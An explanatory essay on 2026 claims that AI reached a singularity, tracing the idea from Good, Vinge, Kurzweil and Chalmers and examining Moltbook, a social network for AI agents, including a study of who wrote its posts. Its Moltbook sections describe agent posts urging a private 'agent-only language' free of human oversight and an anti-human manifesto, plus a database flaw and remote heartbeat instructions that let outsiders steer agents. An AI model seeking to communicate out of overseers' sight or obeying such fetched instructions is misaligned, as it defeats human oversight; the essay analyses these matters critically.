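# Claims that AI has reached a singularity: how they are made and why experts dispute them

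## What "the singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence drives change too fast for humans to foresee or control. Writers have discussed the idea since the mid-twentieth century, mostly as a forecast, with disputes over whether and when it would come. In 2026 several prominent people said it had already come, or at least begun. The entrepreneur Elon Musk said so in January about Moltbook, a social network for AI programs. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

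The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026) that, as far as he knew, none of the people claiming it had arrived had defined the word. Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, argue in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that it has "a precise meaning". They take that meaning from Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, setting off an acceleration that humans can no longer predict or control. Marcus is closer to the truth about how the word is used, because even that definition contains four separate conditions, and the texts behind the idea combine them differently.

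### The original texts

The term entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to point towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The only record of the conversation is that sentence, which is Ulam's paraphrase and does not mention thinking machines. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026) goes well beyond Ulam's account when it credits von Neumann with first conceiving of a point past which humans cannot predict or control technology.

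The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with no more mental potential than a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with the potential of a baby, and a little more on a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and defined "explosive" in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling. If it did have one, people would have to make do with machines that translate languages and write music and poetry very quickly, but mostly without inspiration by the standards of gifted humans.

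Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the passage and spells out a step that Good left implicit, in *The Singularity* (2010). With that step added, the argument runs:

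1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine will be better at it than any person.
3. The first such machine is itself a human design. A designer better than its own designers can produce something better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to each successor.
5. Therefore, if every machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines will follow. This is Good's "intelligence explosion", and it leaves human intelligence far behind.

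Chalmers also restates the argument in terms of levels of intelligence. What he calls "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, where "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise to allow for disasters, a lack of inclination, and deliberate prevention. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems. Chalmers distinguishes intelligence from speed, so a mind that merely runs faster does not count as more intelligent.

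Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted Good's idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence and popularized the word "singularity" for it. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches. Once it existed, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Good had written that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge rejected that proviso, answering that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*.

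Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, interfaces might link people and computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, and biologists might improve the human brain. The other route, which is the most relevant to Moltbook, is that a large computer network and its users might together "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Vinge was thinking of the internet, with its millions of human users. Good had made a similar remark in 1962, that if machines communicated tightly enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

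The inventor Ray Kurzweil changed the meaning again. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, wrote that "we are entering a new era" and described it as a merger of human and machine intelligence. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, culminating in the merger. He also wrote in 2005 that "we are now in the early stages of this transition". *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) describes the merger more specifically, with nanotechnology connecting the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud around 2045. The claim that the transition has begun is therefore more than twenty years old, and its best-known proponent made it while expecting the singularity itself about four decades later.

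Claims that the singularity has begun are hard to refute. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguished a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes years. People might dispute exactly when a soft takeoff starts and ends, even while it is happening.

### Six criteria

These texts contain six conditions that someone might have in mind when saying that the singularity has arrived.

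| Criterion | Where it comes from | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass humans at everything | Good, Vinge | Machines beat the best specialists at every intellectual task anyone sets | Skilled people still do better at some broad kind of task |
| Machines improve themselves | Good | AI designs better AI with little human direction, and each round speeds the next | Progress stalls when people withdraw their own work from it |
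| The future becomes unpredictable | Vinge | Well-informed forecasts start to fail far more often than they used to | Forecasts a few years ahead do about as well as before |
| Humans lose control | Vinge | People try to stop or correct AI systems and cannot | Operators can still shut the systems down |
| Growth diverges mathematically | The strict sense in Chalmers | Doubling times keep shrinking over many doublings | Doubling times hold steady or lengthen |
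| Humans merge with machines | Kurzweil | Brain-computer links carry a large part of people's ordinary thinking | People still reach computers through eyes, ears and hands |

The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the singularity has "got to be good at everything and change everything", and that being very good at even a large number of things would not be enough. By this standard, one clear failure is enough to show that AI has not reached the singularity, however many tasks it does well. Marcus applies the standard to ten tasks, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries; by his count in the summer of 2026, AI could do no more than two. Riemer and Peter object that humans and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale, so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense. Their objection is fair for most comparisons, where each side leads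 on some tasks, but it has less force here because a machine that led on every task would be ahead however the tasks were weighted.

Self-improvement is a matter of degree. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, accepts that AI is slowly coming to do most of the work of improving AI, but he told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as compilers. Engineers' use of AI to build AI is therefore little evidence of a singularity by itself. It also matters how much of the work still depends on people, whether the pace rises from one round to the next, and which parts of the work AI does. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs AI-designed chips, and from one that needs AI-driven chip production too. Vinge suggested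 that if a singularity were failing to arrive, large software projects would collapse and demand for computer hardware would fall behind the hardware's growth.

Unpredictability is the loosest criterion, since people have always been bad at forecasting. A more substantive version rests on an argument that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) attributes to Vinge's school. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play at Deep Blue's level, and likewise nobody can work out what a mind much smarter than their own will do. But this argument makes unpredictability a consequence of superhuman intelligence, so a year of surprising news does not show that such a mind exists.

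People disagree about control partly because they mean different things by the word. Marcus says that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that they refrain mainly out of greed. Vinge would have agreed that AI can be shut off but denied that this helps. He argued that even if every government understood the danger, each advance brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. People who take "control" to mean the power to turn off a given machine will therefore interpret the same facts differently from people who take it to mean humanity's ability to agree to do so. A single AI system escaping its operators for a time is less serious than losing control in either sense, and Marcus notes that poorly controlled AI is not new.

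Divergence is the only criterion that none of the founding writers predicted literally. Chalmers illustrates it with a "speed explosion" in which machine designers double computing speed in two years, then, running twice as fast, double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. He adds that physical limits rule this out. Kurzweil says that growth rates will remain finite, and Vinge explains that he borrowed a mathematical word for a place where some regularity breaks down, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

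Some of these conditions can be met without the others, as Good's own hopes show most clearly. Good hoped that there would eventually be a single machine of this kind, an oracle "under the control of the United Nations". Building it would meet only two of the four criteria discussed here for a singularity. Machines would have improved themselves until they surpassed humans, but humans would still be in control and would not have merged with machines.

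Evidence for one criterion can count against another. Yudkowsky sorts the field into three schools, which stress accelerating change, an unpredictable future and the intelligence explosion, and points out that their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might predict the technology of 2099 by extending the historical trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the second school, which holds that nobody can make such a prediction, and the third, which expects progress by then to be far ahead of the old trend.

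### AGI, superintelligence and singularity

Much of the public argument uses "AGI", "superintelligence" and "singularity" interchangeably. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is intelligence far above the best humans in practically every field. Both are levels of ability, whereas a singularity in Good's sense is a process. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, defines it as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. Either level could therefore be reached without a singularity. Machines could reach human level and then hit the limit that Good considered possible, or human engineers could reach superintelligence by slow steps. Crowcroft thinks that people who talk up AI deliberately conflate AGI with the singularity. Whatever the motive,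 conflating them makes evidence that AI is approaching human level look like evidence of runaway improvement.

### Language models and agents

The machines in the 2026 claims are language models, or programs built around them. A language model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting how a text continues, and further training favours useful answers. After that, as Riemer and Peter explain, the weights stay fixed, so replying to a user doesn't change the network. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. It sends the model a goal, some stored notes and a list of available tools, such as a web browser. If the model's output contains a command, the program executes it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The goal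 is stored outside the network, so the program has to supply it every round. Riemer and Peter conclude that a model learns nothing from what it does. This is true of the weights, but an agent that saves notes can still behave differently later because of what happened earlier.

### The parts of a claim

A claim that the singularity has arrived needs a definition, an observation, and an inference connecting the two. Kurzweil's 2005 announcement has all three. He defines the singularity as the irreversible transformation of human life, ending in the merger. He observes that the capacity of information technology was growing exponentially and that, according to his models, the rate of fundamental technical change was doubling every decade. He then infers that these trends will continue and lead to the merger, an inference a critic could reject while accepting all his figures.

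If a claimant doesn't define the singularity, as Marcus says the executives of 2026 did not, one can only test the observation against each of the six criteria to see which it would support. The inference also needs checking, because some observations would occur whether or not a singularity was under way. An exponential curve has no "knee", the point where Kurzweil wrote that growth becomes noticeable and which he said technology was reaching. The curve has the same shape everywhere, and the apparent bend moves when one changes the scale of the graph. Seth made the same point to Live Science about the claims of 2026, saying that from any position on such a curve, it looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. People living through steady exponential growth would feel that they had reached the turning point in 1985, in 2005 and in 2026, so they cannot use that feeling to identify which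 of those years, if any, was the right one.

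## Moltbook and the claims made about it

Musk's January claim concerned Moltbook, a website that had opened three days earlier. The site works much like Reddit. Users start topic forums, called "submolts", post and comment in them, and vote on each other's posts, but only AI agents are supposed to take part while people watch.

### From launch to purchase

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It connects a language model to a user's files, email and messaging apps so that the model can act as a personal assistant. Steinberger first called it Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic complained that the name resembled that of its Claude models, and later renamed it OpenClaw. Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, had built an agent and wanted it to do more than answer his email. *Moltbook, the Reddit for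 bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he built Moltbook with the agent, as a place for bots to relax "with their own kind".

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, reports 44 posts on the 28th, about 400 on the 29th and about 7,400 on the 30th, when the site became news. Accounts also created 4,464 submolts on the 30th. This is weak evidence of a society organizing itself, because only 486 of the 4,532 submolts in the data had received even one post.

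On 31 January, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* revealed that an open database allowed outsiders to post as any agent. The site went offline for 44 hours while its operators fixed the fault and reset every agent's access key. Meta said on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents but did not mention anything the agents had written.

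The purchase made no visible difference to the number of posts, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026). It recorded a spike of 371,085 posts on 9 February, then between 12,000 and 35,000 a day. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) followed the site until 31 July and found that activity peaked in the second week and then fell. Comments later levelled off, but posts kept declining. Tens of thousands of accounts were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds for three months or more. Reddit was still growing over a period of the same length in 2008.

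By spring a small group of accounts was writing most of the posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counts 3,479 accounts that posted between 19 April and 3 May, and the busiest tenth wrote 78% of the posts. One account posted every 3.4 minutes on average over the fifteen days.

### How an agent took part

The software developer Simon Willison reproduced Moltbook's joining instructions on his blog on 30 January. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, describes the text files that make up an OpenClaw agent. Together, Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, and Lewis give the following picture:

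1. A person installs OpenClaw and chooses a language model for it. A file called SOUL.md describes the agent's character, IDENTITY.md describes how it appears to others, and MEMORY.md holds a condensed history of what it has done.
2. The person sends the agent a link to a file on Moltbook's website, with a request to follow the instructions there.
3. The agent runs the commands in the file, which save a copy on the owner's computer as SKILL.md. This is the agent's manual for the site, with commands for registering an account, reading, posting, commenting and opening new submolts.
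4. The agent registers and sends its owner a link. The owner claims the account by posting a message on X.
5. Following SKILL.md, the agent adds an entry to HEARTBEAT.md, a list of tasks that OpenClaw runs through on a timer. If at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent is to download a further file from Moltbook and follow it.
6. When the timer wakes the agent, OpenClaw loads its character and memory files into the model's input, and the agent fetches posts from the site. It may then post or comment.

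Agents therefore visited Moltbook automatically, but the visits began with a person's decision and followed a schedule the site supplied. Owners usually gave their agents a few simple personality traits. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a post cited by Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, pointed out that owners could also choose a post's topic or dictate its wording. But an agent with permission to edit its own files can change SOUL.md, so its character may drift from what its owner wrote.

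The heartbeat also gave Moltbook's operators a great deal of influence, because every agent fetched instructions from the same place. Willison worried about what would happen if the site's owner turned malicious or someone broke in. The shared source makes self-organization harder to establish, because thousands of agents that start doing the same thing on the same afternoon may have influenced each other or may all have downloaded the same new instructions.

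### How many agents there were

Reports of Moltbook's size differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because they count different things.

| Count | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,912 | 30 January | Registered agents, on the site's own counter | Willison |
| 6,159 | 27 to 31 January | Agents that had posted or commented | Holtz |
| Over 1.5 million | 2 February | Registered agents, on the site's own counter | Live Science |
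| About 17,000 | Early February | Human owners in the site's database | Huamani |
| 183,565 | To 31 July | Accounts that had ever posted or commented | Di Ciocco and colleagues |

The registration counter is the least informative of these. Neowin's *What is Moltbook* reproduces a 31 January post in which Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, said that nothing limited the rate of sign-ups and that his agent had just registered 500,000 accounts. He later put his total at a million, so his test may account for about two-thirds of the 1.5 million registrations.

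The figure of 17,000 owners comes from Wiz's inspection of the database. With 1.5 million agents, the average was 88 per owner, but this is weak evidence that ordinary users ran many bots, because a few people with scripts could have raised it. If Nagli's million accounts were in the database at the time, the average for everyone else was about 29, and a few more people with similar scripts would be enough to produce that too.

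Holtz's figure is so much lower partly because his data end on the morning of 31 January, before most of the registrations, and partly because most agents registered by then had not posted. On the evening of the 30th the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the number of agents as 150,000. Holtz's 6,159 is about 4% of that, though he may have missed a few because he could retrieve at most 1,000 comments per post. The proportion was still small in June, when the site's counter showed nearly 2.9 million agents but fewer than 200,000 had ever been active. Three separate collections of data roughly agree on the number of active agents. Gautam and colleagues found 175,886 posting accounts by mid-April, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents.

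The number of active accounts is the relevant figure for any claim about how the agents behaved as a group, because an agent that never posts gives the others nothing to read.

### What drew attention

The posts that spread most widely outside the site resembled science fiction. One announced a religion called Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a scripture called "The Book of Molt". According to The Week's *Moltbook*, its core belief was that "memory is sacred". This belief has a practical meaning for an OpenClaw agent, which knows about its past only through files that it has to keep short. Many agents wrote about whether they were conscious. In Holtz's sample of about 129,000 posts and comments, the word "consciousness" appears about 8,000 times and the phrase "my human" about 12,000.

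Other posts were threatening. Futurism describes one titled "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called humans a "plague" that "do not need to exist". The technology investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot of it and called it "terrifying". Some posts proposed an "agent-only language" for talking "without human oversight", and one called for private spaces where neither the server nor any human could read the messages. People produced some of this material, either directly or through prompts.

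The rest was more mundane. One agent explained how it had taken control of its owner's Android phone, which Willison thought "genuinely useful". Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* includes an agent that had adopted an error as a pet. The most common subject was money. About 64% of the posts that Gautam and colleagues collected matched their search patterns for cryptocurrency, although such patterns only roughly indicate what a post is about.

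Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, was not surprised that the posts read like science fiction. He told Huamani that the models have learned from Reddit posts and stories about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. If Mollick is right, a single agent on its own would produce much the same musings about consciousness and revolt, so such posts are poor evidence that the agents developed anything together.

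### What Musk, Karpathy and Willison said

Karpathy posted first, on 30 January. He called what was happening on Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". ("Takeoff" is the field's word for a rapid rise to superintelligence.) He wrote that the agents were "self-organizing" and discussing "even how to speak privately". The post, as quoted in *36,000 AI Agents Are Now Speedrunning Civilization*, contains no reservations. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the screenshots Karpathy was quoting turned out to be fake.

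He set out the reservations in a second post late that evening, after people had accused him of overhyping the site. He now called Moltbook "a dumpster fire", said that people had faked or explicitly prompted much of the content, and advised against running the software. He did not know whether a "coordinated 'skynet'", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, was coming, but he thought Moltbook resembled "the toddler version" of a fictional AI takeoff. He was sure that it was "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale".

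Huamani's claim that Karpathy "backtracked" is only partly right. Karpathy withdrew his enthusiasm for what was on the site, but he insisted that he was not overhyping large networks of autonomous agents "in principle". He argued that so many capable agents had never shared one permanent place to read and write, and that the consequences would be very difficult to predict.

*Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that on Friday, 30 January, Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, reacted to Moltbook by posting "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah." The next day Musk answered a post of Karpathy's with "Just the very early stages of the singularity", adding that humanity was using "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun". The remark about the Sun is true, but it concerns how much room there is for growth,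 not what the agents were doing. Musk did not say what he meant by "singularity" or what about Moltbook showed that one had begun.

People often quote Willison alongside the other two because he called Moltbook "the most interesting place on the internet right now". But his post never mentions a singularity, and it describes much of the content as "the expected science fiction slop". He was blunter a few days later, telling the *New York Times* that "Most of it is complete slop" and that the bots "just play out science fiction scenarios they have seen in their training data". Willison writes in *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed* that when the newspaper checked its facts with him, he asked it to say the bots' talk had "entertained" him rather than "intrigued" him, since he had seen this sort of thing before. He did see Moltbook as evidence that agents had become much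 more powerful in the preceding months, but that claim is about individual agents and does not depend on what they did as a group.

### From self-organization to singularity

Neither Musk nor Karpathy set out an argument. Karpathy's posts supply parts of one, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supplies another. Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, describes sites like Moltbook as a "giant, shared, read/write scratchpad" and asks how agents might use it for "large-scale coordination". A reasonable reconstruction is:

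1. The posts on Moltbook come from AI agents acting on their own, and not from people writing through them.
2. The agents respond to and influence one another, and their interaction produces things that nobody programmed or prompted, such as a religion. In other words, they form a society.
3. Such a society can do more than its most capable member, because each agent can build on what the others have written.
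4. Agents are quickly becoming more numerous and more capable, so societies of them will before long exceed human intelligence and escape human control.
5. Therefore, Moltbook is a very early stage of the singularity.

This is close to one of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, in which a large network "wakes up", except that Vinge's network included its human users. It relies on two of the criteria for a singularity, that machines surpass humans and that humans lose control. Clark also raises the possibility of self-improvement, asking what would happen if someone picked out the Moltbook discussions that solved real problems, trained new models on them, and released those models on the site. That would be the kind of loop Good had in mind, but Clark does not report that anyone has done it.

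Step 4 is a forecast, and Moltbook's history gives it little support. Karpathy thought people disagreed about the site because some were looking at the current point and others at the current slope. The slope looked extremely steep on 30 January, but Nagli's script produced much of the later growth in registrations, and posting was declining by the end of February. Karpathy could fairly reply that he was talking about networks of agents in general, which may grow even if this one shrinks. The evidence would then have to come from somewhere other than Moltbook. Step 4 also requires more than a group that outperforms its best member, because such a group could still be far less capable than people.

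Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) quotes Aakash Gupta, who writes about product management, as saying that human oversight had "moved up one level", from supervising each message to supervising the connection. This partly supports Musk, since it means that nobody was reading most of what the agents sent each other. But supervising the connection still let the operators stop the agents. When they took the site offline after the breach, no agent could post on it until they brought it back.

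## Who wrote Moltbook's most alarming posts

The argument that Moltbook is an early stage of the singularity assumes that AI agents wrote the posts of their own accord. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, told Fortune (2026) that the site probably held a mixture of posts written by people, posts written by AI, and posts written by AI on a subject that a person had picked. Only posts whose subject the AI also picked fit the assumption, and readers of the site could not tell which those were.

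### Forged posts and advertisements

People could easily pose as bots on Moltbook. An agent posts by sending the site's server a short request containing a secret key, and a person can send the same request by hand. A *Wired* reporter passed as a bot with help from ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* adds that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was AI.

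The open database that 404 Media had revealed made forgery even easier, because it exposed the agents' keys. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* says that 404 Media confirmed the fault and demonstrated it with the permission of Jameson O'Reilly, the researcher who found it. Wiz found the same fault independently, and its researchers rewrote a live post, which was still possible after the operators' first repair. While the fault lasted, a stranger might have written even the posts on a well-known agent's page.

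The database does not fully support Wiz's conclusion that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The number of bots per owner doesn't show who chose the bots' words. The fault allowed people to forge posts, but it doesn't show how often anyone did.

Stewart instead examined the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication, and 9to5Mac quotes his findings. Two traced back to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics* likewise reports that the post Karpathy had highlighted came from a human. These findings badly undermine Karpathy's remark about private speech. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the site, because Stewart chose screenshots that had spread widely, and people with something to sell have the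 most reason to make a post spread.

An agent called eudaemon_0 shows how hard it can be to tell what comes from the person and what comes from the program. It alarmed many human readers by campaigning for encrypted messaging between agents. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, found that the agent's owner had built the messaging app it recommended. He thought the agent was being excessively loyal rather than rebellious, perhaps with some direct prompting. But a program evidently wrote most of what the account posted. Lewis counts 6,224 comments from it in eleven days, with 19% of the gaps between them shorter than a second.

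Other owners told their bots what to write. One X user published screenshots in which he told his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity", according to the Daily Dot.

*Humans can post on Moltbook*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that people wrote two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular Moltbook posts and 54 of the 93 posts it flags as power-seeking. If all 93 were among the top 1,000, about 8% of the human posts and 12% of the AI posts were power-seeking. The post does not explain how it distinguished human posts from AI posts, so these figures are only suggestive. If they are right, people wrote most of the power-seeking posts because they wrote most of the popular posts, not because they were more inclined to write about power. Popularity on Moltbook is also a poor guide to what the agents liked. One post had 316,416 upvotes when Alexander looked, which he attributed to a trick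 by its owner to promote a cryptocurrency.

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how content spreads online, reviewed about 47,000 posts from the first three days and judged authorship "fundamentally ambiguous". Some later work also left the question open. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, for instance, did not check whether the accounts it studied were non-human.

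### Li's timing study

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, objected that the institute had treated a difficulty as a conclusion. Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, thought the timing of posts could show who was behind them. An agent that posts when its heartbeat timer triggers it should leave fairly even gaps between posts, but a person who prompts it at will makes the gaps less regular. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts from the site's first fourteen days.

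For each account he calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts. This is the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how far they typically lie from their average, divided by the average itself. Two invented agents show how it works:

- One agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the coefficient is about 0.09.
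- Another leaves gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 9, 0.5 and 14 hours. The average is 4.8 hours and the standard deviation about 5.7, so the coefficient is about 1.2.

The two agents post at a similar average rate. What differs is how evenly they do it.

Li labelled an account autonomous if its coefficient was below 0.5 and human-influenced if it was above 1.0. He left comments out of the calculation because an agent may comment whenever another account mentions it, regardless of its timer. He also required at least five posts, which left 9,838 accounts, or 17.6% of the total. He labelled 15.3% of these autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% mixed.

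To check the labels, Li used the 44-hour shutdown as a natural experiment. The operators had reset every key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected agents that depended on human prompting to return at a different time from the others. He took the labels as confirmed because 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall.

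He then traced six subjects that had made headlines. For each, he searched for keywords, found the earliest matching post, looked up the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the subject was before and after the shutdown.

| Subject | Earliest match (UTC) | Author's timing | How many times smaller its share was after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 2.5 | Human |
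| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | 2.5 | Human |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 2.9 | Human |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Mixed | 7.2 | Human |
| "My human" | Not given | Unclassified | 3.9 | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not given | Unclassified | 1.6 | Unclear |

Li classified a subject as human-seeded if its first author had a coefficient above 1.0 or if its share had fallen by more than half. He made an exception for "my human", because Moltbook's instructions to agents included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today". He concluded that the claims of consciousness, the religion and the manifestos were "likely human performances staged through AI intermediaries".

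Li also found that four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) had written 131,399 comments, or 32% of those he had collected by 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, and nearly all of their dated comments came on a single day. The 32% depends heavily on which comments he collected. Moltbook's own counts gave 3.86 million comments over the fortnight, and 131,399 is only 3.4% of that.

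These four accounts are clearly automated, and Li is probably right that a person was flooding the site on purpose. They also show that an automated account isn't necessarily autonomous, since a script can post thousands of comments while doing exactly what its owner set it up to do.

### Testing the measure

The main difficulty is that an agent can post irregularly without human intervention. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and has a one-in-five chance of posting each time. If *p* is the chance of posting at each wake-up, the number of wake-ups from one post to the next has an average of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. The coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the average, which is √(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.2, the coefficient is about 0.89, so Li's method would label the agent "mixed" although no human intervened. Such an agent would have to post on more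 than three-quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous. The account that published the first anti-human post in Li's data has a coefficient of 0.881, almost the same as the agent in this example.

Random skipping alone cannot push the coefficient above 1, but two events during Li's fortnight could. The first was the shutdown, which could leave an agent with ten gaps of exactly 4 hours and one of 44, giving a coefficient of about 1.5. Li says he discarded gaps shorter than a second, but he mentions no correction for the shutdown. The second was a change to Moltbook's instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of the site's files and found that the heartbeat went from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every wake-up for two days on each schedule would have a coefficient of about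 1.2. Li's method would label both agents human-influenced, although both follow their timers perfectly.

Real agents behave irregularly too. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting in early March and found irregular timing in 99 of them. One had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. Their calculation included comments, which Li left out, so it does not directly contradict his figures, but it does show that bots work in bursts. Lewis notes that an agent might depart from its schedule because another account mentions it, the site makes it wait and retry, its owner's laptop shuts down, or the owner runs out of credit with the company that supplies the model. Lewis concludes that although regular timing can establish automation, an irregular schedule does not prove that a person wrote the posts.

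Li had hoped that other signs of human involvement would support his timing measure. He looked for promotional language and forced-sounding talk of being an AI, and he checked whether the X accounts that owned the agents looked disposable. Neither was related to timing, with both scoring 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li interprets this as evidence that each signal captures a different aspect of human influence. That is possible, but he had introduced these comparisons as a check on the timing measure, saying that the signals "should correlate with human influence". A simpler interpretation is that at least one of the signals does not measure human influence, and the comparison does not show that timing does.

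That leaves the shutdown as the main support for the labels, and it has several problems. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so the order in which agents returned mostly reflects how quickly their owners noticed. An owner who reconnected an agent within the hour may have left it alone afterwards. The calculation may also be partly circular. The shutdown left a very long gap in the record of any account that posted before it and returned soon afterwards. That gap alone can make an account's timing look irregular, and accounts that started later don't have it.

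Li's account of the shutdown is also inconsistent. He writes in one place that human-influenced agents returned first, but elsewhere he reports that 47.9% of accounts active from 3 to 6 February were autonomous, and explains that agents running on heartbeats resumed "before human operators re-engaged". His methods section dates the shutdown from the afternoon of 31 January to 3 February, nearly 68 hours. Elsewhere he starts it on 1 February, which would give the 44 hours. But his data include comments from 2 February, when the site should have been down on either dating, and Zerhoudi and colleagues also find a spike in activity around that date. Li warns that errors may remain because he completed the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools.

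Li stresses that none of the six subjects began with a clearly autonomous account, which is weaker evidence than it looks. He could classify only four of the accounts that started them, and only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would have about a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones. The keywords are also broad, including "existence" for consciousness and "humans are" for hostility, so the earliest match may have had nothing to do with the posts that later made headlines.

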